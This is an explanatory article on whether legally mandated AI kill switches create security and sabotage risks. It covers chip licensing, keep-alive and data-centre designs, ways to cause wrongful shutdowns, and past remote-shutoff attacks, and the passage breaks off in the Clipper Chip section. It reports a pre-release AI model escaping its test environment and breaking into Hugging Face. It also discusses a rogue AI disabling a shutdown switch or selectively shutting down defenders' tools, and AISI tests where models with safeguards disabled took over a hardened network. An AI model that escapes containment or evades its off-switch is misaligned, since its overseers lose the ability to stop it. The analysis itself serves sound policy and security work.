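# Mandated AI kill switches as a security and sabotage risk

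## What is an AI kill switch, and why call it a security risk?

An AI kill switch is a control that stops an AI chip, a data centre or an AI service on command, whether or not the user agrees. Several proposed laws would require one. The security objection is that a hacker, a dishonest employee or a hostile government could also use the switch, or trigger it with a false alarm, to shut down systems that other people depend on.

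People want an emergency stop for AI because they fear losing control of it. According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), a pre-release OpenAI model got out of its testing environment in July 2026, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Within days, two members of Congress had introduced a kill switch bill. In a factory, a kill switch is roughly a big red lever. For AI, it is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality", Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Scribner (2026) points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that there is no single plug to pull, because powerful AI systems run across many computers at once. A switch could go in several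 places, and the security problem differs in each.

### Where the control can sit

An AI chip (also called an accelerator or GPU) is a processor for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100. Nitzberg suggests building a keep-alive signal into every data-centre chip, so that the chip stops working if it doesn't receive a message from the authorities each minute. Scribner describes a related design, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed in 2024. In that design, the chip needs an operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless someone renews it. Whoever can grant or withhold the permission controls the switch, and that might be a regulator, the chip's maker or the two together. When they use it, everything running on the chip stops, whoever owns it and whether it is a rogue AI or a hospital's scheduling software.

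A kill switch can work by sending a chip a stop command or by withholding a signal the chip needs to keep running, and the two designs fail in different ways. If a chip stops only when it receives a stop command, an attacker has to forge that command, and an owner can evade the control by disconnecting the chip from the network. A chip that needs a keep-alive signal soon stops when disconnected, which prevents this evasion. But it is also easier to attack, because blocking a message usually takes less skill than forging one. An accidental failure at the sender's end would also stop the chip.

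In a data centre, the kill switch belongs to the operator, often a cloud company that rents its machines to others. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that cutting the servers' power or network connection may be enough, and that this is technically trivial at a single site: "You literally unplug a cable." He called doing it worldwide almost impossible. A shutdown stops all work on the affected machines, including work for customers unconnected to the emergency, unless the operator has software that can pick out one customer's jobs.

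**The hosted model.** Most people use AI models over the internet, on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can shut off a model for every user at once, which also disables every product that other firms have built on it. Other models in the same data centre keep running. The developer cannot shut off copies of the model that outsiders have already downloaded to their own machines.

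**Some kill switches stop a single agent or account.** An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks for someone, often with passwords or other credentials to that person's systems. MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. Scribner reports that an operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and that it then blocks the credentials the agent would need to continue. Whoever administers the account controls the switch, which doesn't affect agents on other accounts.

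The harm from a *wrongful shutdown* (one that results from an attack, a dishonest insider, a false alarm or an abuse of authority) depends a great deal on which of these controls causes it. Someone who takes over one firm's agent account can stop that firm's agents, while someone who took over the licensing system for an entire line of chips could in principle stop every one of those chips, in every data centre and country that had bought them. The objection is therefore strongest against controls in the chip and applies much less to a cable in a locked room.

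### The security vocabulary

Most of the argument relies on a few terms from computer security, several of which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its public glossary.

NIST defines a system's *attack surface* as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or extract data. A *remote* shutdown control, which works over a network, extends that surface to the path that carries the command, the software that checks it, and the computers and people that issue it. A *local* control, which needs someone at the site, adds hardly any such points, because anyone who can reach the breaker could cut the cable anyway. Companies that run hosted models can already turn them off, so that control is part of their attack surface whether or not a law requires it. But a law requiring a remote off-switch on chips that have none today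 would give attackers a new way in.

*Firmware* is the low-level software that runs a device. NIST defines it as programs and data that are stored in hardware and cannot change while they run. The maker can usually update firmware between runs, and an update is one obvious way to add a shutdown control to a chip or change the rules of an existing one.

A chip that accepts updates, licences or stop commands from a distance needs a way to verify who sent them, usually a digital signature. The sender keeps a secret number, the *signing key*, and uses it to compute a signature for each message. The chip stores a matching public number, which lets it check signatures but not make them. If anyone alters even one character of the message, the check fails. However, the check cannot show who used the key. The chip will also accept signatures made by a thief with a copy, so the safety of a very large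 number of chips may depend on how well a few people guard the key.

Critics of kill switches most often call them *backdoors*. NIST defines a backdoor as an "undocumented" way of gaining access to a computer system, which would exclude a kill switch that a public law requires and the maker describes in the manual. Critics use the word more broadly, to mean any way into a system that was deliberately built to bypass its normal protections. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected backdoors and kill switches together in 2025. The broader meaning is more useful here, because disclosing that a control exists doesn't stop someone from stealing the key to it. But the narrower one explains why the two sides sometimes misunderstand each other. A supporter hears an accusation of secrecy and answers that the switch is set out in the statute, which is true but doesn't address the critic's concern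 that it could be misused.

### Why this differs from a backdoor in encryption

Critics of kill switches borrow from an older argument over whether makers of encrypted messaging services should give the police a way to read messages. Part of that argument applies to kill switches too. In both cases, a designer creates a special power for trusted people that untrusted people have a strong reason to try to obtain.

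A stolen kill switch does a different kind of harm from a stolen encryption backdoor. Someone who steals a backdoor can read private messages, perhaps for years, and the victims may never find out. Even if they do, the loss of secrecy can't be undone. The threat from a kill switch is to *availability*, which NIST defines as timely and reliable access to and use of information. More loosely, it means that a system works when its users need it. Someone who turns off a data centre learns nothing about what was in it, and the victims notice immediately. They may be able to turn the machines back on, in an hour or in a month, and the damage is whatever went wrong while they were off.

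The lesson that spies could use such a control quietly for years does not transfer very well, because sabotage is easy to notice and an attacker who uses a kill switch reveals that he has it. But a saboteur may need to use it only once, at a moment he chooses, and a stolen key can go unnoticed until then. The encryption debate also offers little guidance on how much harm an outage would do, which depends on who was relying on the system and whether they had a fallback.

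### Who decides, and who presses

People also use "kill switch law" for three different legal arrangements. A law can require a company to be able to shut its system down, but leave the decision to the company. It can let an official order the company to shut the system down. Or it can give the government a way to shut the system down without the company's help. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) combines the requirement to be able to shut down with the power to order a shutdown. It doesn't give the government a way to shut systems down itself, so the company's staff would carry out the order.

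How an attacker could misuse a kill switch depends on who controls it. If the company alone decides when to shut down its AI, the attacker has to break into the company or deceive it. If the government can order a shutdown, the attacker can also forge an order or feed false evidence to the official who issues one, but people at the company still have to carry out the order and can call to check it first. If the government can shut down the AI directly, an attacker who gained control of the switch would need nobody's cooperation, and if one switch reached several companies, the attacker could shut down all their systems at once.

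Some people want the more dangerous arrangements because companies may be reluctant to shut down their own systems. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned" for a company to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, since a shutdown loses it business and gives its competitors an opening. DW made a related point that the House bill, even if it passes, will rely on the cooperation of profit-seeking companies. Each step that makes a shutdown harder for a reluctant company to avoid also removes a person who might have caught a false one, and this trade-off seems hard to avoid. Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considered it still "dangerously unclear" in October 2026 who would trigger the kill switches that lawmakers want, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

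### Where the debate came from

Two documents from 2024, one on chips and the other on models, cover most of what people now argue about, though both are no longer current.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) surveys ways governments might steer AI through the hardware it needs. Its nineteen authors, who came from OpenAI, several universities and research institutes, disagreed about which ideas were good. One idea was to enforce rules remotely, through the chip. A small extra processor on the chip would hold a licence in the form of a signed digital certificate, and firmware updates would deliver changes to the rules. A regulator would renew the licence periodically, while the chip's producer ran the system from day to day. If the licence expired or was not genuine, the chip would slow down or stop. The paper gives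 export control as an example. Governments now restrict who may buy advanced chips because they cannot see what buyers do with them, and a licence of this kind would let them restrict the use instead.

Sastry and colleagues raised the security objection in the same passage as the proposal. They warned that a mechanism for disabling chips remotely could be exploited by malicious people or by "misaligned autonomous AI systems", meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The result could be large financial losses and, in some circumstances, danger to human life. The risk from misaligned AI is awkward for the proposal, because stopping such AI is a main reason for wanting the switch. They also wrote that an attacker might "disable or otherwise manipulate" computing infrastructure. Manipulation is a concern because a channel that can install new rules on a chip may be able to install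 other things as well, in which case someone who stole the signing key could do more than shut chips down.

None of this came from an experiment. Sastry and colleagues called all these enforcement mechanisms highly speculative, left out much of the engineering, and thought remote enforcement might be warranted only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high. They did not estimate how likely an attack on such a mechanism would be. Their warning is a good reason to examine a design closely, but it doesn't establish whether a particular design is safe enough.

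The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), commonly known as SB 1047, applied at first to models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train, and to certain costly modifications of them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill defined this as stopping the training, and stopping the model and all its derivatives (copies and modified versions) where the developer controlled them, so the duty did not cover copies controlled by other people.

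SB 1047 also put a switch in the data centre. When a customer rented enough computing power to train a model of that size, the computing cluster's operator had to be able to shut down the resources under that customer's control. A California State Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version mentioned only resources for training, but the text that passed in August 2024 covered resources for training *or operating* models. Covering operation matters more for the security objection, because shutting down a service hurts the people who use it, whereas a halted training run mostly hurts the company paying for it.

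The bill required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it did not give the government a shutdown button. Developers had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would use the capability, and the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene if they broke the law. A developer carrying out a full shutdown had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, but that clause concerned only deliberate shutdowns by the developer. The bill also required reasonable cybersecurity for the model and its derivatives, even against sophisticated attackers, but it did not single out the shutdown control for protection.

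The governor vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill's rules depended on a model's size and cost, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous, and ignored whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. The message does not mention the shutdown duty, so we cannot tell from the veto whether Newsom thought kill switches were a security risk.

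US bills on both chips and models have followed, including the Chip Security Act. The AI Kill Switch Act reached the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, and McEachran (2026) reported in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a Republican congressman introduced the AI Emergency Button Act that September.

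## How could a shutdown control be misused?

A shutdown takes several steps. Someone detects a problem, someone with authority decides to act, someone signs the command, a network carries it, the chip or service stops, and later someone starts it again. An attacker who wants to cause a wrongful shutdown can interfere at any step. One may be enough, because the people and machines at later steps usually act on what they receive.

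Suppose that a regulator can order a chip maker to stop a whole line of AI chips.

### The steps of a shutdown

**Detection.** An attacker can provoke a false alarm by distorting the evidence a regulator uses to detect an emergency, such as a developer's report or a reading from the chips themselves. One example is *location verification*, which checks where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to servers at known places. If the replies come late, the regulator can't rule out that someone has moved the chip to a forbidden country. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests this might not be a problem, because the regulator could simply "assume the worst". That makes sense if the owner is slowing the replies to hide a smuggled chip, but an outsider could also slow an honest owner's connection. If the regulator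 shuts down every chip it suspects, the attacker can deprive the honest owner of the chips without a key or any access to the switch. The paper lists how to reduce such false positives as an open research question.

**Authorisation.** An attacker can also threaten the official who decides whether to order a shutdown, or deceive them, perhaps by posing as a trusted company. Deception is easier when the official has little time to check the evidence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that authorities may need to shut systems down rapidly, for instance when a rogue AI is running in a data centre or someone is using AI for a large cyberattack. An attacker can invent such an emergency to rush the decision. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown makes it less useful to threaten one of them, but it protects much less against deception if they all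 rely on the same false evidence.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sets out a design for licensing chips in which two signing keys need protection: the regulator's key for licences and the manufacturer's key for firmware. What a thief could do with a stolen key depends on the design. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, someone who steals the key used to sign those commands can stop the chips.

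If chips instead need a licence to keep running, stealing the licence key disables the off-switch, because the thief can issue as many valid licences as he likes (*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, 2025). To cause a wrongful shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key. Nobody could then renew the licences, and the chips would be permanently disabled. The obvious protection is to keep backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

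A compromised update channel is worse than a single forged command, because new firmware can change which commands a chip accepts. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, an attacker could steal the manufacturer's signing key, or get an employee to introduce a backdoor or produce a modified version of the firmware. Either way, the altered firmware would have a valid signature. It might behave normally until the attacker activated it, and by then it could be on a great many chips.

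If chips need a licence or a keep-alive signal to run, an attacker can stop them by blocking its renewal, either by cutting their connection to the licensing service or by overwhelming the service with traffic. The chips stop once the current licence expires. With the minute-by-minute signal that Nitzberg suggested, a very short interruption would be enough. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends licences that last for days, so that staff have time to restore the connection or deliver new licences another way, even by carrying storage devices to the site. But a rogue AI could then also keep running for days after the regulator had decided to stop it.

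An attacker who shuts down chips may also sabotage the restart to prolong the outage. They could damage the records that show which chips were running legitimately, or use altered firmware to make the chips reject a genuine restart command. Recovery after a key theft could be slow even without sabotage. In the licensing design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip holds the licence provider's public key in memory that nobody can modify, so owners cannot substitute their own key. The provider could not replace it after a theft either, unless the designers had put a spare key in the chip from the start.

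Better cryptography helps with some of these failures, but not with false alarms or deceived officials, because in those cases the right person signs a valid command with the right key.

### Four kinds of attacker

The people who might misuse a shutdown control start from very different positions and have different goals. AI systems are also a potential threat, both as tools and possibly as attackers themselves.

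| Attacker | Access at the start | Likely gain from misusing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Outside hackers | The public internet, plus any passwords they can buy or steal | A ransom, or publicity |
| Insiders | A genuine account, and perhaps a role in approving or signing commands | A bribe, or revenge on an employer |
| Hostile states | Spies, money, time, and legal power over people and firms on their own territory | An outage in a rival country at a moment of their choosing |
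| AI systems | Whatever access someone has given them, from none to a full set of credentials | Whatever the person directing them wants; a rogue system might want to avoid being stopped |

Outside hackers must complete the most steps to reach a shutdown control, but AI is making the early steps easier. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers were finding familiar mistakes faster, which raises the risk for any organisation that holds a shutdown key and still makes those mistakes.

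An insider may not need to break into anything. An employee who puts a backdoor in firmware already has permission to work on it, and an official who approves a bad order may only have to click a button. Hackers and spies try to recruit or impersonate insiders for the same reason, so the categories overlap in practice.

A mass shutdown is impossible to hide, so it suits a hostile state in an open conflict better than one that wants to go on spying quietly. On the scale that O'Gara and colleagues borrow to rank attackers, the top level is for those who will spend heavily and don't mind being discovered. A state that holds the switch lawfully might also abuse it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the main objection to remote disablement is political rather than technical, because whoever holds the authority has leverage that many other states would find unacceptable.

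AI systems are harder to classify as insiders or outsiders. A model working for a hacker is like a faster and cheaper outside hacker, while an AI agent that a company has trusted with its passwords starts out more like an insider. A rogue AI, acting for nobody, would have a clear reason to disable the switch but a less obvious reason to trigger it, since stopping every chip would probably stop the rogue AI too. It would gain more from a selective shutdown, for example of the AI tools that defenders were using against it. Sastry and colleagues warn that misaligned AI might manipulate computing infrastructure as well as disable it, which could be read as including this kind of selective shutdown.

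During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems they were not supposed to reach, as Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most of them used basic means, such as exposed passwords or other credentials.

### The UK test of AI attackers

In November, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a more demanding test. It tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that did sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which AISI published on 1 December, reports the results. In earlier tests of this kind, AISI had deliberately left a weak route for the models to find, but Zero Energy had no such route and followed many standard defensive practices.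 Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that each model received one objective, administrator control of the research systems, and no further help.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In April, it was still news that a model could complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

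Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack would be:

- AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which normally limit their help with hacking, so the results don't describe what the public versions will do.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they could reach internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outwards.

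Because of that mistake, the test is better evidence of what the models can do after gaining a foothold than of how they would get one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the test can't show whether a model would escape detection or do real damage on a live network. The network was also small, with no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search. However, Zorz notes AISI's view that the models could do better with bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide.

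AISI did not test a kill switch. Administrator control of an office network would not by itself give an attacker the signing key, which a careful organisation would keep on a separate, specially protected device. But it might be enough to alter the evidence an official relies on, or to send a convincing request from a colleague's account. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a switch whose commands begin on an ordinary office network than against one that needs several people to use separate hardware.

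The $168 price also means defenders can no longer safely assume that only a few well-funded groups have the skill for such an attack, at least if attackers can get a comparable model without its safeguards. OpenAI places both Astra models at its "Critical" level for cyber capability, which it defines partly as the ability to devise and carry out new attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI said its results support the rating.

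The same results also give people a stronger reason to want a kill switch.

### Correlated failure

Data centres routinely cope with individual chip failures, but a shutdown through a shared control produces *correlated failure*, in which many devices fail together from one cause.

A shared shutdown key can make all chips fail together. In a hypothetical fleet of a million chips, each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being out of action on any given day, independently of the others. On average 1,000 chips will be out, and the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, so the operator can cover the failures with a small stock of spares. If instead the chips never break, but each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone misuses a single signing key to stop them all, the average is still 1,000 chips a day. But on most days nothing happens, and about once in three years all million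 chips stop at once. The spares stop too, and so do the machines of every other firm that might have rented out capacity.

A shared key is the clearest cause, but a single licensing service for all the chips has the same effect if it goes down. So does a single firmware update with a serious fault, even without an attacker.

In 2010, long before anyone proposed shutdown controls for AI, energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart electricity meters with a remote off switch, mainly to move customers who hadn't paid onto a prepayment tariff. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria warned that year, in *Who Controls the off Switch?*, that this created security problems on a scale the companies had never faced. A later paper, *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), noted that an attacker who switched meters off and on might also disturb the frequency of the power grid. That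 would also harm people whose own meters the attacker hadn't touched.

Something similar could happen with AI chips, since a hospital may depend on a supplier that depends on a hosted model. The harm from an outage is therefore likely to grow faster than the number of chips stopped. Stopping a million chips once would probably do much more harm than stopping 100,000 chips ten times in different years.

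*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, to limit what a thief gains from any one key. If a million chips were divided evenly among ten keys, one misused key would affect 100,000 chips. But if the same staff keep all ten keys in the same building, a single break-in or corrupt manager may still be enough to compromise them all.

### Weighing the risk

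A control can be open to misuse and still be worth having, just as a fire alarm is worth having although people sometimes set it off for fun. What matters is whether a mandate prevents more harm than it causes. A simple inequality sets out the comparison. A mandate reduces expected loss if

p × r × A > q × M

where

- *p* is the yearly chance of an emergency that calls for a shutdown which would not happen without the mandate;
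- *r* is the switch's reliability, meaning the chance that it works in such an emergency;
- *A* is the loss that a successful shutdown averts;
- *q* is the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown that the mandate adds;
- *M* is the cost of a wrongful shutdown.

The left side is the average loss the switch prevents each year, and the right side is the average loss it causes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose p is 0.1%, r is 0.5 and A is $1 trillion. The switch prevents an average of $500 million of losses a year. If q is 1% and M is $20 billion, it causes an average of $200 million, so the mandate is worth having. If q is 3%, it causes $600 million, and the mandate does more harm than good. The two sides are equal when q is 2.5%.

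Two people could therefore reach opposite conclusions only because one puts the added risk at 1% and the other at 3%. AI chips have no remote off-switch of this kind today, so there is no record from which to estimate the figure.

The other terms are uncertain too. An emergency counts toward p only if nobody would have ended it without the mandate. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down AI that is confined to data centres as fairly straightforward technically. In those cases, the mandate helps only if the operator would otherwise refuse to shut the AI down or wait too long.

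Reliability, r, may be the most neglected term. The same paper describes a worse case, in which many copies of an AI run on ordinary consumer hardware or a network of hijacked machines, and it might be impossible to find them all. A switch built into data-centre chips would not reach those copies. A rogue AI might also attack the switch before anyone used it. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.5, the switch would prevent only $100 million a year in the invented example, and the mandate would fail even with q at 1%.

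Both A and M depend on how much the switch turns off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that unplugging an entire data centre also stops any important non-AI computing there, and it advises against putting the two in the same building. Separating them would reduce the damage done by both wrongful and justified shutdowns. The damage from a justified shutdown matters for A, which should be the loss the shutdown averts minus the damage it does.

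The inequality omits some factors, such as the cost of building the switch. It also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equivalent to a certain loss of $1 billion. Someone especially concerned with avoiding catastrophe will give rare disasters more weight, which usually favours the mandate. But a mass wrongful shutdown is also a rare disaster, so the extra weight can also count against the mandate.

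The value of q should include only the risk that the mandate adds, and the easiest mistake is to include risk that already exists. Suppose attackers already have a 2% chance each year of causing a $20 billion outage by other means, and the mandate raises that to 3%. Then q is 1%, and the mandate passes the test in the example. A critic who entered the full 3% would reject the mandate, even though two-thirds of that risk exists without it.

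The risk a mandate adds depends on the control. A law that only required companies to keep their existing off-switches for hosted models might add almost nothing to q, and could even lower the risk if it made them guard those controls better. Even with a new remote switch on chips, some of the danger already exists. Owners already install firmware signed by the manufacturer, so someone who stole the manufacturer's key might be able to disable chips today through a firmware update. Only the further risk from the new command, key or licensing service belongs in q.

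## What happened with remote shutoffs in other technologies?

Remote shutoffs for AI chips have no track record, so the closest evidence comes from technologies that have had remote controls for years, such as power grids, satellite modems, office laptops, cars and phones. Attackers have taken over some of those controls and used them to turn things off.

### Ukraine's power grid, 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies in Ukraine, using the companies' own controls. According to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, several people operated the circuit breakers remotely, using either ordinary remote-administration tools or the industrial control software itself. The companies believed the hackers had obtained genuine logins beforehand. The three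 attacks took place within 30 minutes of each other. The technology news site eWeek reported that they affected about 27 substations.

The hackers also sabotaged the restart by wiping some of the companies' computers, corrupting the firmware of devices that linked substations to the network, and scheduling the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. Staff still restored power within a few hours by running the grid by hand, but the companies were still working under constraints when the alert came out two months later.

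That manual fallback is the part of this case that applies least to AI chips. A power company wants its engineers to be able to override the remote control, but the designer of a chip off-switch does not want owners to have that ability, because they could also use it to ignore a justified shutdown. If hackers stopped such chips and then damaged the restart system, data centre staff might have no equivalent of a breaker to close by hand.

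The account comes from interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The American team didn't independently review the technical evidence, though other reports and documents supported what the staff said. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

### Viasat's modems, 2022

On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, tens of thousands of satellite modems lost their connection to KA-SAT, a European broadband network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) traces the attack to a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device that lets people connect to a private network from outside. The attackers used it to enter the network from which staff managed the modems, then sent genuine management commands to many modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' memory,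 which left them unable to connect. Large numbers went offline within about 45 minutes.

The attackers who hit Viasat improvised a kill switch from commands that existed for other reasons, and the company found no evidence that they had tampered with its firmware or its update process. So a remote channel to many devices can become an off-switch even if nobody designed it as one. This slightly strengthens the case for a mandate, because some of the risk exists already. But critics can point out that the attackers broke into one trusted network and disabled equipment in many countries.

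Most of the victims had nothing to do with the war. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. According to the cybersecurity news site The Record, US and EU officials think the attackers wanted to disrupt the communications of Ukraine's government and military, but 5,800 wind turbines in Germany also malfunctioned. The turbines kept generating electricity, but their maker, Enercon, could no longer monitor or control them remotely.

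The attack reached only one section of Viasat's network, a consumer section that another company's subsidiary ran on Viasat's behalf. Government customers whom Viasat served directly through the same satellite stayed online. This outcome supports dividing devices into separately controlled batches to limit the damage from an attack.

The network was fully stable within several days, but many modems were still not working. A factory reset would have repaired them, and some customers received a fix over the air. Viasat decided that it was more efficient to send other customers new modems. By 30 March, five weeks after the attack, it had shipped nearly 30,000.

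### Stryker's laptops and phones, 2026

The closest match to a hijacked kill switch is the attack on Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, because the attackers apparently used a feature designed to put devices out of use. Many employers install device-management software, such as Microsoft's Intune, so that they can erase a lost or stolen laptop remotely. On 11 March 2026, someone used such software to erase Stryker's devices in bulk. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* relays the most detailed account, from an unnamed source of the news site BleepingComputer. In that account, the attackers took over an administrator's account, used it to create another with the highest privileges, and wiped nearly 80,000 devices in three hours.

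The number of devices erased is disputed. A group called Handala took credit for the attack and, according to the trade publication MassDevice, claimed to have erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence* reports more than 200,000 devices as fact. Stryker has a little over 53,000 employees, so 80,000 devices would be about one and a half per employee and 200,000 would be nearly four. The lower figure is easier to believe, and the attackers had an obvious reason to exaggerate, but the 80,000 figure depends on one anonymous source.

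Accounts also differ on whether the attackers used malware. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first said that the company had found none. The company corrected this on 23 March, after investigators found a malicious file that let the attackers run commands and hide their activity but couldn't spread. The US Justice Department called the incident a "destructive malware attack". CISA (2026), in an alert a week after the attack, instead warned other organisations about the misuse of legitimate management software. These accounts are compatible if the file helped the attackers stay hidden and the ordinary wipe command did the damage.

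Stryker's medical products, including networked ones, kept working. But the company had trouble taking orders, making products and shipping them, and some patients waiting for personalised implants had their operations rescheduled. In court documents quoted by The Record, prosecutors said that the attack had in some cases interfered with emergency care in Maryland. Some hospitals there had cut their connections to Stryker for fear that the attack would spread, and clinicians had to rely on radio and verbal descriptions. Part of the harm therefore came from hospitals turning off systems that nobody had attacked. In a filing on 9 April, 29 days after the attack, Stryker said that its manufacturing was fully operational again and that the attack had materially affected its results for the quarter.

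CISA's advice afterwards included requiring a second administrator to approve any mass wipe. This is a simple form of quorum control, in which a command is valid only if at least *k* of *n* separate key-holders approve it. A second approval might not have been enough by itself at Stryker, where the attackers could reportedly create new administrators. The rule also has to cover the appointment of new approvers, and CISA recommended applying it to changes in administrators' roles too.

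Handala claimed the attack less than two weeks after war broke out between the United States and Iran, on a website that the Justice Department says Iran's intelligence ministry controlled. Western governments blamed Russia for the Viasat attack. In all three cases, the suspected attacker was a state in an armed conflict.

### A dealership's cars, 2010

An insider can do something similar with far less skill. Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, fitted cars it sold on credit with a small box that received commands from a website. If a buyer fell behind on payments, staff could disable the ignition or sound the horn. Early in 2010, more than 100 of its customers found that their cars wouldn't start or wouldn't stop honking. Some missed work or had to have their cars towed.

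Wired reported at the time that police had arrested a man the dealership had recently laid off. The dealership had closed his account, but he allegedly logged in with a former colleague's account and worked through a list of about 1,100 customers in alphabetical order. The trouble lasted five days and stopped only after every employee's password was reset.

The intrusion involved no clever hacking. The dealership had taken the obvious precaution of closing the intruder's account, but it had made the mistake of letting any one employee's password work on every car. The intruder still couldn't stop a car that was already running, because the box had been designed without that command, the most dangerous one.

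### Anderson and Fuloria on electricity meters

Anderson and Fuloria expanded on their 2010 warning about smart meters a year later in *Smart meter security*. They wrote that a country at war often tries to cut off its enemy's electricity by bombing power stations, and that doing it by computer would be even better for the attacker. If every home has a meter with a remote switch, the country has a "strategic vulnerability" that it didn't have when disconnecting a customer meant sending someone in a van.

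They did not think an attacker would need the keys that energy companies use to sign commands. Modern meters could support up to 200 different instructions, and an attacker might find a harmful way to combine them. An attacker might also get in through the software updates, the billing system or the procedure for switching a customer to a new supplier. The attack on Viasat eleven years later fits this part of the argument well, since the attackers disabled the modems with management commands and apparently left the firmware alone.

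Anderson and Fuloria expected that after a successful attack on smart meters, the government would have to let any competent electrician bypass the disabled meters to restore power. Contractors might then spend a year or more visiting every house. They cited a small precedent from South Africa, where customers in Soweto discovered that a type of prepayment meter set itself to maximum credit when the voltage dropped far enough, and began throwing chains over the power lines to make it drop. Because the fault was in meters already installed, the company had to physically replace 55,000 of them. Anderson and Fuloria estimated that replacing 100 million smart meters across Europe would cost perhaps $20 billion and take five years.

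The Ukrainian attack shows why the location of the switch matters. It affected about 27 substations and 225,000 customers, or more than 8,000 customers per substation on average, so a crew that got one substation working could restore power to thousands of homes. If the attackers had disabled the meters instead, someone might have had to visit each home. An off-switch inside every AI chip is more like the meters than the substations. The visits would be quicker because data centres keep thousands of chips in one building, but if the attack left the chips permanently unusable, the owner would need replacements, which can take a long time to get.

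Anderson and Fuloria predicted such an attack but did not estimate how likely it was. For a related device, the gateway that would connect a home's appliances to the meter, they recommended a manual override so that people could switch it off until the maker had a fix. As with the Ukrainian breakers, a manual override is hard to offer to the owner of an AI chip, because the chip is meant to shut down on command even if its owner objects.

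### What Matt Blaze found in the Clipper Chip

Critics of AI kill switches, including Nvidia, often cite the Clipper Chip as the classic example of a government control that turned out to be insecure. The US government announced the chip in April 1993. It encrypted conversations on telephones and similar devices so that no outsider except the government could listen in. Within about a year, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had found a serious flaw, which he described in a 1994 paper, *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The flaw did not let hackers read private messages, though people sometimes retell the story that way.

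Two Clipper devices scrambled each conversation with a temporary secret number, the session key. Before they could talk, they also had to exchange a block of 128 bits called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, lists what it contained:

- the chip's serial number (32 bits);
- the session key, encrypted with a key unique to that chip (80 bits);
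- a checksum, a short number computed from other data so that the receiving chip could detect a false LEAF (16 bits).

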